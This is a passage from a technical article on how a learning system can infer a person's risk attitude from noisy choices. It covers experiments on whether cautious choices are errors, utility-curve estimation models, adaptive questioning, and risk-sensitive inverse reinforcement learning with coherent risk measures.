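Bernheim and colleagues compared three such checks in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, a person chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks (the "+1" tasks) and $1 below it in the other half (the "−1" tasks). For a 90% chance of $30, which averages $27, the sure amount was $28 or $26.

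This design removes the bias in Holt and Laury's list. A risk-neutral person takes the sure amount in every +1 task and in no −1 task, or 50% of the time overall, as does someone choosing at random. Random slips alone therefore can't push the total above 50%. The participants took the sure amount 74% of the time.

**Checking understanding.** Before each choice, people filled in a table with the chance and payment for each color of ticket in the gamble. They got 11% of these tables wrong. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong, so misunderstanding made people look slightly less cautious. It also weakened the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky found, in which people become more willing to gamble when an experimenter scales down both chances of winning. The reversal was about twice as large when the tables were right, so by this check neither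 the caution nor the reversal is an error.

To see how much the check misses, Bernheim and colleagues gave people riskless versions of the same tasks. One option paid a stated amount, and the other paid an amount people had to calculate, such as 0.9 × $30. The larger amount is always the right choice, yet people took the smaller one 11% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic and preferred the option that needed none.

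With real gambles there is usually no right answer, but some pairs of choices are inconsistent. When people faced both versions of a gamble, 6% of the time they turned down the higher sure amount and then accepted the lower one. For example, someone might choose a gamble over a sure $28 but take a sure $26 over the same gamble. Checking their tables caught only a quarter of these reversals. Some people may have been nearly indifferent, so not every reversal is necessarily a serious error.

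**Asking for confidence.** People rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, since a choice they doubt may be a mistake. They gave ratings below 50 to 11% of the choices between gambles and sure amounts. They had taken the safe option in 43% of these low-confidence choices and 78% of the others. An analyst who removed the low-confidence choices would conclude that people are even more cautious than they seem, and that many of their gambles are errors.

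Oprea tests whether caution is a mistake by checking if people choose similarly when the risk is removed. In the version of the experiment where people filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they took the sure amount over the gamble 76% of the time. In the riskless versions, they took the stated amount 64% of the time, although it was the larger one in only half the tasks. An analyst relying on this resemblance would conclude that the caution is an error.

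The second and third checks give opposite results, so a learner that applied both would treat people's gambles and their safe choices as unreliable. Bernheim and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why the results differ.

### What low confidence means

Six hundred new participants were asked to explain the choices they were least sure about. Four of the possible reasons, such as not understanding the options or using a shortcut that might be wrong, imply that the person thinks the choice could be better. Four others, such as being nearly indifferent or having chosen an option that might turn out badly, do not. Each reason came with an example about a man named Chris choosing between two social events, and 83% of the participants passed a test on telling the reasons apart.

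For gambles, people's top-rated reason implied a poor decision in only 22% of cases. In half the cases, it was the riskiness of the option they had chosen. A low confidence rating for a gamble therefore often reflects the chance of losing rather than doubt about the decision, which would explain why the confidence check flags gambles. For riskless tasks, the top-rated reason implied a poor decision in 52% of cases, so the same confidence rating can mean different things in different tasks.

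The wording of the question might explain this result, so they asked 349 more people a more precise one, which was how certain they were that the option was their best decision given their preferences and the available information. People gave their highest rating to a reason that implies a poor decision in 38% of the gambles, and to one of the other reasons in 81%. These add up to more than 100% because people could rate several reasons equally highly.

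### Why the riskless tasks look similar

The pattern-matching check has a different fault. The experimenter has to make a riskless task look like a gamble so that the two can be compared, and some people then mistake it for a real gamble and apply their usual caution. Their choice is an error, but that doesn't show that the same caution is an error when the risk is real.

The tables that people filled in before choosing give direct evidence of this. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people described a payment as random when it was certain. In those cases, they took the stated amount 71% of the time. When they recognized that there was no risk, they took it 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%.

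In another experiment, Bernheim and colleagues used Oprea's format but reminded half the participants that the riskless tasks involved no risk. With the reminder, people took the stated amount 53% of the time, compared with 60% without it. Among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the figure was 49%. The same people took the sure amount over a real gamble 81% of the time.

That last figure also bears on Oprea's reply to his critics. He had argued that people who make comprehension errors are mostly those who put in little effort and so take the same shortcuts in both kinds of task. If so, people without such errors should be less cautious about gambles too, but in these experiments they were slightly more cautious. Oprea had also argued that his comprehension questions cleared up the confusion, because participants had to correct each wrong answer and their error rate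 fell by more than half as they went along. But in the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, which used a different quiz, people who made errors later misread more of the riskless tasks despite being corrected.

People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In one experiment, 82% of participants said they had done arithmetic in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% for the gambles. This makes it less likely that the same calculation errors cause both patterns.

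A small preference for the stated amount remains even when people recognize that nothing is at risk. In a final experiment, Bernheim and colleagues varied which option required a calculation. When option A was worth less, people correctly chose B 93% of the time if only A needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only B did. People seem to avoid amounts they have to calculate, which resembles caution about their own arithmetic.

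Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither confidence ratings nor pattern matching reliably identifies improvable choices. Their results show that people's caution about small gambles does not depend on misunderstanding the odds or the prizes, but not that the caution is always deliberate. People can understand every number in a gamble and still fail to work out which option they would like best, and no current check reliably detects this failure. The stakes were also low, with a top prize of $30 and a one-in-five chance for each person of being paid for one of their choices.

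### Before calling a cautious choice an error

An engineer can still learn a lot by combining these checks and following up on the answers. Suppose a demonstrator keeps picking S, the certain 8, over R, the gamble on 10. The table shows what the engineer could find out and what the learner may conclude.

| What to ask or change | What the person does | What the learner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
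| Offer a certain 10 instead of 8 | Sometimes still picks R | These choices are slips, because R never pays more than 10, and some choices of S may be slips too |
| Ask how often R fails and what failure costs | Gives a different answer from the engineer's | Nothing yet; find out who is right |
| Correct a confirmed false belief and offer the choice again | Switches to R | S was an error |
| | Keeps S | The false belief was not what made the person cautious |
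| Offer a certain 9, described in the same way as R | Takes 8, but thinks the 9 is a gamble | Nothing about R; explain and ask again |
| | Takes 8, and knows the 9 is certain | The format or the arithmetic is causing errors; simplify both and repeat the original choice |
| | Takes the 9, but still prefers S to R | The risk in R explains the choice, not the format |
| Ask why the person is unsure | "I might end up with nothing" | Nothing; this is true of any gamble |
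| | "I didn't follow the options" | Set the choice aside, explain, and ask again |

A misunderstanding is a reason to set a choice aside, but not enough reason to reverse it. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people sometimes pick the right option for the wrong reason. Someone who wrongly believes that R fails half the time, and who also dislikes gambles, would pick S even without the false belief. The helper should switch to R only if the person chooses R once they know the facts.

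The facts should include the totals over repeated choices. If the demonstrator makes the choice 100 times and keeps the total, always picking S earns 800. Always picking R earns 900 on average, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of earning under 800. A person who was considering one choice at a time may well switch after seeing those totals. If they do, S was an error for the series, though it may still be what they want when they face the choice only once.

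If the person understands all this and still picks S, the engineer can present an argument against the choice, as Ellsberg did with Savage's axioms, and let the person reconsider. Whether the person switches may depend on the argument. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on whether people break the axioms of rational choice by mistake or on purpose, and compared the results across axioms. A change of mind also doesn't always correct an error. Bernheim and colleagues warn that even irrelevant information can change people's choices, for instance because they guess what the experimenter wants to hear. One safeguard is to give some people the best argument for S and others the best argument for R. If people move toward whichever argument they heard, their new choices are little evidence of whether the old ones were errors.

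Many of these checks also work outside the laboratory. The driver who keeps a four-second gap believes hard braking is ten times as common as it is. An engineer can show the driver how often cars on that road brake hard, then track the gap over the next few weeks. If it shrinks to three seconds and stays there, the learner should count the fourth second as an error, but not the third unless another check gives it a reason to.

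## Estimating a risk attitude from noisy choices

Suppose the engineer has cleared up every misunderstanding and the demonstrator still picks S 95 times in 100. A helper that will choose between other gambles for this person needs to know how cautious they are. The five choices of R could come from a very cautious person who often slips or from a mildly cautious one who rarely does, so the learner has to estimate caution and noise together.

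### Two parameters and one question

Most researchers use a curve with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the one behind r, Holt and Laury's measure of caution:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), or ln x when r = 1.

"Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes which option the person prefers.

A failure of R pays nothing, which has a utility of zero as long as r is below 1. The person therefore prefers S when

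8^(1−r) > 0.9 × 10^(1−r), or 0.8^(1−r) > 0.9.

Taking logarithms gives 1 − r < ln 0.9 / ln 0.8 ≈ 0.47, which gives the threshold of about 0.53. At r = 1 or higher, getting nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so the person would refuse R no matter how rarely it failed.

To allow for noise, the learner applies the Boltzmann model to average utilities instead of average payoffs:

P(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [U(S) − U(R)])).

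Economists call this the logit model, and they call a close relative with normally distributed noise the probit model. The log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices is

95 ln P(S) + 5 ln(1 − P(S)),

and with more questions the learner adds a similar term for each. It then looks for the r and β that make the total as large as possible. With this one question, the total peaks when P(S) is 0.95, which requires β [U(S) − U(R)] = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. That is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit perfectly. A second question, such as a certain 7 against R, can separate them.

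| r | β | Predicted share choosing 8 over R | Predicted share choosing 7 over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32.1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 12.6 | 95% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 95% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 95% | 92% |

Many researchers add a third parameter, the tremble κ, which is the chance that a person picks the opposite of what they intended. The probability of S becomes (1 − 2κ) times the logit probability, plus κ. With κ = 0.05 and a very large β, every r between 0.53 and 1 fits the 95 choices. A choice between a certain 10 and a certain 8, like the tenth choice in Holt and Laury's list, helps estimate κ.

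The estimate of r also depends heavily on how the engineer records the worst payoff. If a failure of R paid 1 instead of nothing, the threshold for preferring S would rise from 0.53 to about 0.97. An engineer who adds a little of the money the person already has to the payoffs will therefore get a very different r from the same choices.

### When more caution predicts more gambling

The logit and probit models can predict that a more cautious person will gamble more often, which can ruin the estimate of r. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 one time in ten and $1 otherwise. Anyone whose r is above about 0.19 prefers the $5. In the logit model with β = 1, the probability of gambling falls to 22% as r rises to about 0.75, but then increases, reaching 39% at r = 3 and approaching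 one half as r rises further.

Strong curvature shrinks differences in utility. The slope of the CRRA curve at a payoff of x is x^(−r), so at $5 an extra dollar adds about 0.30 to the utility of someone with r = 0.75 but only 0.008 to that of someone with r = 3. If β stays the same, so does the size of the noise. For the more cautious person, the noise is then much larger than the difference in utility between the options, and the model predicts something close to a coin flip.

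Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one option and bolder people the other. It arises for both CRRA and the curve −exp(−ax), and for any noise that has the same distribution for every option. As a result, two very different values of r can predict the same choices, and the fitted r may have a ceiling, however cautious the person is.

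An obvious repair is to give each person their own noise level. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that this is not enough. In their example, Anne is more cautious than Bob (r = 0.8 against 0.3) and also less noisy (a noise variance of 0.5 against 1). Each chooses between a certain amount and a 50-50 gamble with the same average, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled. The probit model predicts how often they pick the certain amount:

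| Certain amount | Gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled stakes | Bob, tripled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne picks the certain amount more often than Bob at the original stakes, but less often when the stakes are tripled. Tripling the payoffs multiplies every difference in CRRA utility by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so Bob's choices become consistent much faster than hers. In the first row, Bob starts to pick the certain amount more often than Anne once the stakes have roughly doubled. An engineer who fitted this model to only the tripled choices would conclude that Bob is bolder, even though he picks the certain amount more often.

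Sung and Wincelberg call this a risk-aversion reversal and identify which utility functions make it unavoidable. Let u_A be the utility function of the more cautious person and u_B that of the other. Some pair of options will produce a reversal, whatever the noise, if and only if the ratio of curvatures

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit as x varies. For two CRRA curves with coefficients a and b, the ratio is (b/a) x^(a−b). For Anne and Bob that is 0.375 × √x, which grows forever.

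Adjusting the noise doesn't help. We can see this by replacing each gamble with a small chance of playing it and otherwise the certain amount. The utility differences then become so small for both people that the probability of playing safe rises almost linearly with the difference. The comparison between Bob and Anne therefore depends only on whether the ratio of his utility difference to hers exceeds the ratio of his noise level to hers. If the first ratio can grow without limit, it will eventually exceed the second. The argument still works when the noise varies smoothly from one pair of options to another, or when the model compares the sums of money that the person finds as good as each option.

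The theorem places no limit on payoffs. If no payoff can exceed a known maximum, the ratio has an upper limit for any two CRRA curves with positive coefficients, and some noise levels avoid reversals. But the fitted noise levels may not avoid them, and a helper may later face larger payoffs than those in its data.

### Competing remedies

Nathaniel Wilcox identified the problem before Apesteguia and Ballester did, and proposed dividing each difference in utility by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst payoffs on offer. For S and R, the scaled utilities are 0.8^(1−r) and 0.9, so the predicted share of S rises steadily with r. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this method can fail when the options involve more than three possible payoffs.

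They recommend a random-parameter model, which puts the noise in r itself. Each time the person chooses, their coefficient is r plus a random shock, and they pick whichever option is better for that value. With shocks from a logistic distribution of precision λ,

P(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ (r − 0.53))).

A higher r now always means more choices of S. One question still can't determine both r and λ, since r = 0.82 with λ = 10 and r = 1.12 with λ = 5 both predict a 95% chance of choosing S. The model also needs a tremble, because without one it gives zero probability to choosing a certain 8 over a certain 10.

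Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. They estimated r at 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most cautious fifth of participants, the estimates were about 1.46 and 1.87. The gap widens with caution, as their theory predicts, but nobody knows the participants' true values of r, so we can't tell from this comparison which model's estimates are more accurate.

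The two models also explain the demonstrator's five choices of R differently. In the logit model they are slips, because the demonstrator's utility function always favors S. In the random-parameter model they may come from moments when the demonstrator was bolder, and only trembles are errors. The 100 choices alone therefore don't show whether a helper that always picks S would be correcting the demonstrator's errors or ignoring changes in their attitude to risk.

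Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree that the usual logit model has a problem but think its critics demand too much. They describe two gambles that both pay 4 a third of the time. The rest of the time, one pays 10 and the other is equally likely to pay 9 or 12. People whose risk aversion r is above 4.91 prefer the first gamble, and the preference is strongest at about r = 6. It weakens at higher r because an extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst payoff, which is 4 in both gambles. A model may therefore be right to predict that such a person chooses almost at random.

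Keffert and Schweizer therefore apply the requirement only when greater caution also makes people care more about getting the safer option. Under that condition, a model must predict that more cautious people choose the safer option more often. The measure of how much someone cares is the amount of money that would have to be added to every payoff of the worse option to make it as good as the other. For someone with r = 0.8, this means adding about 0.33 to both payoffs of R. Choices between a gamble and a certain amount always meet the condition, so the critics' demand is reasonable for S and R. Keffert and Schweizer also propose a model that applies the noise to the added amount, and this model always meets their weaker requirement.

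They compared five models on the same Danish data, including logit, the random-parameter model and their own. When each person had their own noise level and tremble, all five gave similar estimates of r within the range that the questions could measure. When everyone shared one noise level and one tremble, the logit model compressed all the estimates into the range from −1 to 1. Sharing the noise parameters changed the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 people under logit, but for at most 54 under any other model.

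Individual noise levels largely fixed the logit model here, which seems to conflict with Sung and Wincelberg's results. But the Danish questions all had similar stakes, and Anne and Bob's reversal appears when the engineer applies the fitted model to larger stakes. Individual noise levels may be enough for a helper that acts at the stakes it learned from. Reversals are a second reason, after Rabin's theorem, not to extrapolate a utility curve to much larger stakes.

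Sung and Wincelberg recommend replacing the single CRRA curve with a weighted mixture of two. The engineer picks one curve that is bolder and one that is more cautious than anyone the learner is likely to meet, then estimates how much weight each person gives to the cautious one. For any two such mixtures, the ratio of curvatures stays bounded, so reversals no longer follow from the utility functions, though they can still occur if the more cautious person is much noisier.

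### Designing the questions

A better noise model can't make up for a poor set of questions. Slips pull the number of safe choices toward half the list, so the engineer wants questions on which slips push in both directions. Anyone with r above 0 should prefer a certain 9 to R, and the thresholds for a certain 8.5, 7 and 6 are 0.35, 0.70 and 0.79. Someone with r = 0.53 should therefore take the certain amount in the first two questions and R in the other two. If that person sometimes picks at random, the slips add as many safe choices as they remove, on average.

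The same four questions are unbalanced for a person with a different r. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) examine how much a balanced design can help when people's attitudes are unknown. They reused the two price lists from their earlier study, in which errors push the estimates in opposite directions, and fitted a random-parameter model to the answers of 1,396 Danes. On the first list, r was 0.015 lower for each extra correct answer on a 20-item reasoning test. On the second list, r had no clear relationship with the test score.

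When Andersson and colleagues pooled the lists, the apparent effect fell to 0.009, which was still marginally significant. When they also let the noise and the tremble depend on test scores and other personal characteristics, it fell to 0.007 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The drop from 0.009 to 0.007 is small compared with the margin of error. As in the earlier study, people with higher scores made fewer errors. Andersson and colleagues conclude that researchers need both balanced questions and a model that lets noise vary between people.

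Slips were very common in this sample. With one tremble rate for everyone, the pooled estimate was 0.26, equivalent to choosing at random in about half the rows. Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates for their Danish sample ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. An engineer therefore shouldn't borrow a tremble rate from another study, even one from the same country.

Varying the stakes tests the CRRA assumption. If every payoff in S and R is ten times as large, CRRA implies that the threshold stays at 0.53. For someone with r = 0.8, the logit model's predicted share of S choices rises from 95% to 99% because the utility difference has grown, while the random-parameter model's prediction stays at 95%. If someone's choices change much more than either model allows, CRRA is probably the wrong curve for them. This is a realistic possibility, because Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the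 cash prizes grew.

Repeating a question measures noise directly, because a stable attitude to risk can't explain different answers to the same question. If the person is inconsistent only when the two options are about equally attractive, a low β or λ is the likely cause. If they are just as inconsistent when one option is far better, trembles are more likely. The engineer should space out the repeats, because someone who remembers an earlier answer may give it again.

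### Choosing each question from the answers so far

A fixed list wastes questions. Someone who has turned down a certain 9 in favor of R several times is unlikely to accept a certain 6. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that picks each question in light of the previous answers. It chooses from a finite list of candidate risk attitudes. Theirs are ways of scoring a spread of possible losses, such as the average of the worst 10%, but the same steps work for three values of r, say 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8:

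1. Give every candidate the same probability, here one third.
2. Take the two most probable candidates and find the question that best separates them. For each candidate, the method calculates how much worse off it would be, by its own score, with the other's choice. It multiplies the two losses and picks the question with the largest product. A certain 8 against R separates 0.3 from 0.6, and a certain 7 against R separates 0.6 from 0.8.
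3. In a small share of rounds, 1% in most of the simulations, pick the two candidates at random instead. This keeps the method from neglecting the right candidate after an unlucky run of slips.
4. Ask the question. Multiply the probability of every candidate that favors the chosen option by 0.55 and that of every other candidate by 0.45, then rescale so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat until the estimate settles or the questions run out.

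If the person takes the certain 8 in the first round, the probability of the value 0.3 drops from 33% to 29%, and the probabilities of the other two values rise to 35% each. These changes are small because the factors 0.55 and 0.45 describe someone who follows their true preference only slightly more often than not. The method therefore works without an estimate of how noisy the person's choices are, but it learns more slowly than it could from someone who rarely makes mistakes.

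Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the right candidate approaches one exponentially fast as the number of questions, m, grows. The probability left on the other candidates is on the order of exp(−cm + O(√(m log m))) for some positive constant c. The proof assumes that the right candidate is on the list, that the two options are never equally good under any candidate, and that on every question the person picks the option they prefer with a probability above one half by at least some fixed margin.

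The guarantee is very weak because its proof relies only on the rare rounds in which the method picks candidates at random. With the settings from the simulations (19 candidates, 1% random rounds and a person who answers correctly 60% of the time), the bound rules nothing out until the person has answered trillions of questions.

A rougher calculation gives a better idea of what to expect. Each answer that separates the right candidate from a rival multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.22. If the person is right 60% of the time, then after 100 such questions the right candidate has about a 97% chance of being ahead, typically by odds of about 55 to 1. If the person is right 95% of the time, about 22 questions produce the same typical lead.

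The simulation results are consistent with this estimate. Liu and colleagues built questions from the historical returns of 100 large American companies and simulated investors who answered them. When an investor followed their true preference 60% of the time, the method had provisionally identified it after about 100 questions. When the investor did so 90% of the time, the method settled faster and fluctuated less, and choosing questions adaptively worked better than picking pairs of candidates at random. No real people took part, and few would answer 100 questions about portfolios without getting tired. Liu and colleagues list fatigue as a cause of slips.

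In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used adaptive questions to learn clients' risk preferences for automated investment advice. Liu and colleagues report that the method's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions. The method is slower than choosing from a short list because it recovers more of the structure of a client's preferences. But it assumes that clients always choose in line with their preferences.

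### What random slips leave out

The method can choose only from its list of candidate risk attitudes. Liu and colleagues simulated someone who cared about the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, when the nearest candidate on the list was the average of the worst 10%. The method gave that candidate a probability close to one. They regard this as a success, since the two attitudes are similar. But the high probability means only that this candidate fits the behavior better than the others on the list. A helper that assumes the person has exactly this attitude may neglect the rarest and worst outcomes, which this person cares about most. An engineer can rerun the method with a finer list, although similar candidates take longer to tell apart.

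The other limitation is that the method assumes slips are random. A false belief can make someone choose against their own interests on the same question every time, and asking more questions then makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a risk-neutral person believes that R fails 25% of the time instead of 10%. To them R is worth 7.5, so they always take a certain 8 over R and R over a certain 7. Someone with correct beliefs and an r of 0.6 would make the same choices. With the candidates 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the method will choose 0.6 and estimate very little noise.

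The random-parameter and logit models would err in the same way, because both questions involve the gamble the person has misjudged. A gamble whose odds the person understands can expose the mistake. Offered a certain 4 or a coin flip for 10 or nothing, someone with an r of 0.6 should take the 4, because the coin flip is worth only about 1.8 to them. The misinformed risk-neutral person should take the coin flip, which is worth 5 to them.

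## Inferring how a demonstrator weighs bad outcomes

A utility curve explains caution by changing how much each payoff is worth, while other models keep the payoffs fixed and give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to infer these weights from a person's actions, which Singh and colleagues extended for their driving study.

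### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single score, and the person picks the option with the lowest score. Two examples are the average loss and the worst possible loss. To apply this to S and R, we can define the loss as the payoff's shortfall from the top prize of 10. S then has a certain loss of 2, while R has a loss of 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise.

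A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions that Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999:

1. Monotonicity: if one option never costs more than another, whatever happens, its score is no higher.
2. Translation invariance: adding a cost of 3 to every outcome adds 3 to the score.
3. Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the score.
4. Subadditivity: the score of two costs taken together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.

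The fourth condition means that diversifying never makes a risk worse. Suppose a person judges gambles by the average cost in the worst tenth of cases, which is 10 for R. If they instead play two independent copies of R at half the stakes, both fail only 1% of the time, and this average falls to 5.5.

These conditions describe a rational assessment of risk, but people don't always meet them. The third implies that multiplying all the prizes by 90 doesn't change a person's preferences, but Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the cash prizes grew. The second implies that an unavoidable loss makes no difference. A coherent model therefore can't explain why a driver follows more closely once a missed flight is almost certain, unless the costs have changed.

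But coherent measures avoid two problems with utility curves. Adding the same sum to every payoff never changes the choice, so it doesn't matter whether the engineer counts the money a person already has. Refusing a small bet also doesn't imply absurd refusals of large ones. In Rabin's example, someone who gives losing a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.5 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200.

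### The risk envelope

Artzner and colleagues also proved a representation theorem. A risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that, for every uncertain cost Z,

score(Z) = the largest value of Σ_i q(i) Z(i) for any q in P.

Here Z(i) is the cost of outcome i, and q(i) is its probability under the distribution q. The set P is the risk envelope. The person acts as if the true distribution were whichever member of P makes the option's expected cost highest. If P contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution, the person considers only the worst possible outcome.

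The envelope can explain people's choices between Ellsberg's urns, which no single probability could. Suppose a person's envelope for drawing red from the unknown urn runs from 45% to 55%. A $100 bet on red is then worth $45 in the worst case, and so is a bet on black. With the known urn, either bet is worth $50, so the person prefers that urn for both colors. Singh and colleagues point to a similar model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which predicted people's one-off choices under unknown odds better than several competing models.

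The best-known coherent measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction a of outcomes. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives its envelope as the set of all distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/a. R fails 10% of the time, so a person who averages over only the worst half of outcomes (a = 0.5) acts as if it failed 20% of the time.

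| Worst fraction considered (a) | Weight on R's failure | What R is worth | Choice against a certain 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 10% | 9 | R |
| 0.5 | 20% | 8 | Indifferent |
| 0.4 | 25% | 7.5 | S |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5 | S |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | S |

The person therefore prefers S whenever a is below 0.5.

### Caution and pessimism in one model

A risk-neutral person with a false belief would have the same 20% threshold, so the model can't use this choice to tell a dislike of risk from a mistake about the odds. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this equivalence. Minimizing CVaR is the same as minimizing the average cost under the worst modeling errors within a fixed error budget.

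This is convenient for someone designing a cautious robot, because one calculation protects against both bad luck and a faulty model. It is a problem for a helper, though, which should respect an aversion to risk but correct a false belief.

Suppose three people all value R at 7.5, but for different reasons. The first knows the odds and considers only the worst 40% of outcomes. The second is risk-neutral when the odds are known, but isn't sure how often R fails and allows for anything from 5% to 25%. The third is risk-neutral and wrongly believes that R fails exactly 25% of the time. All three prefer a certain 8 to R and R to a certain 7, but their answers to two other questions distinguish them.

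| Person | A certain 4, or a coin flip for 10 or nothing | A certain 1, or 10 if R fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the risk | Takes the 4 | Takes the 1 |
| Unsure of R's odds | Flips the coin | Takes the 1 |
| Believes R fails 25% of the time | Flips the coin | Bets on failure |

As before, the coin flip identifies the person who dislikes risk. The bet on failure reverses which outcome is bad, so the person who is unsure now worries that R might fail as rarely as 5% of the time. The person with the false belief still expects failure 25% of the time and values the bet at 2.5.

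### Ruling out probabilities one action at a time

Majumdar and colleagues infer the envelope by elimination. Suppose first that the learner knows the costs and that the person never slips. The learner starts with every possible distribution in the envelope and does the following for each action:

1. Find the distributions under which no small change to the action would lower its average cost.
2. Among those, find the one that gives the action its highest average cost, and call that cost τ.
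3. Remove from the envelope every distribution that gives the action an average cost above τ.

The first two steps form a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The third step is justified because, if the action was the person's best choice, its cost under at least one distribution from step 1 must be as high as its worst-case cost in the true envelope. Its cost therefore cannot exceed τ under any distribution in the true envelope.

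Suppose a driver keeps a gap of g seconds. The loss is (g − 1)² if the car ahead drives on normally and (11 − g)² if it brakes hard. If it brakes hard with probability q, the gap with the lowest average loss is 1 + 10q seconds. A risk-neutral driver who knows that q is 10% therefore keeps a two-second gap.

The learner observes four seconds, which is best only if q is 30%. At that probability, the average cost is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21. Any q above 30% would give a higher cost, so the learner removes those values and keeps everything from 0 to 30%. It will correctly predict a four-second gap in the same situation, but it still can't tell whether the driver believes q is 30% or knows it is 10% and is being cautious.

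To find the lower end of the envelope, the learner needs a situation in which braking by the car ahead would help the driver, as it may when the driver wants to overtake. The driver with the false belief still acts as if the chance of braking is 30%, while the cautious driver acts as if it is 10% or less.

Singh and colleagues prove that the learner's predictions match the person's choices exactly, given unlimited error-free demonstrations across all situations and a convexity condition on the costs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true envelope. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, prediction errors were small after 10 demonstrations, and the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20.

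Usually the learner doesn't know the costs either. If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, each expression in the linear program contains products of a probability v(j) and a feature weight c(h). Majumdar and colleagues replace each product with a single unknown, z(j, h), which keeps the problem linear. Singh and colleagues then recover the weights by summing z over all outcomes, and the probabilities by summing it over all features. This works because the probabilities and the weights each sum to one. Each corner of the estimated set gives a separate estimate of the weights, and widely scattered estimates suggest that the separation has failed.

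Elimination can't allow for slips. If the driver in the example once follows at two seconds out of impatience, the learner removes every probability above 10%. It can't restore them when the driver goes back to four seconds, so one bold slip erases the safety margin. Majumdar and colleagues list outliers and changes in a driver's policy as open problems for this reason.

They tested this version on ten people who used a joystick to follow a car that changed its movement at random every two seconds. An on-screen timer showed when the next change would come. The most cautious participant dropped far back just before each change and then closed up again, although the lead car slowed in only 2.5% of its changes. The method predicted the following distance more accurately than a risk-neutral learner for eight of the ten people, by up to about 30%. For one person, its error was twice the risk-neutral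 learner's, and the inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution.

The most cautious participant retreated further than the method predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person may have overestimated how much the car slows down because they had rarely seen it happen. An envelope can change only the probabilities of outcomes on the engineer's list, so to represent a fear of something worse, the engineer has to add that outcome. Majumdar and colleagues propose adding an even slower speed that never occurs.

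### Fitting the envelope and the costs together

Real driving involves a series of decisions. Majumdar and colleagues split each decision into a "prepare" phase, before the other car makes its next move, and a "react" phase afterwards. Singh and colleagues let the driver look two moves ahead. The driver first applies the risk measure to the costs that could follow the second move, then includes the results in the costs of the first move and applies the measure again.

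This nesting keeps the driver's assessments consistent over time, but it also compounds the caution. Suppose each of two moves has a 10% chance of going badly, and the driver considers only the worst half of outcomes each time. The driver then treats the chance that both go badly as up to 20% × 20% = 4%, when it is 1%. Applying the same rule once, to the combined outcomes of both moves, would raise that 1% to at most 2%.

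Elimination becomes impractical here, because the learner sees only how the driver reacted to the move that happened. It would have to work out what the driver would have done after every other move, and those plans depend on further plans. Singh and colleagues therefore describe the envelope with a small set of numbers, a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each move. They choose these limits and the cost weights together to make the observed driving as likely as possible. The probability of each maneuver by the driver follows the Boltzmann model, with the risk score in place of the average cost:

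P(maneuver) ∝ exp(−β × risk score).

A slip now lowers the likelihood of the true envelope without ruling it out. But Singh and colleagues can no longer guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope. Their procedure also doesn't estimate β, so if the engineer sets it badly, the estimated limits and weights may shift to compensate.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

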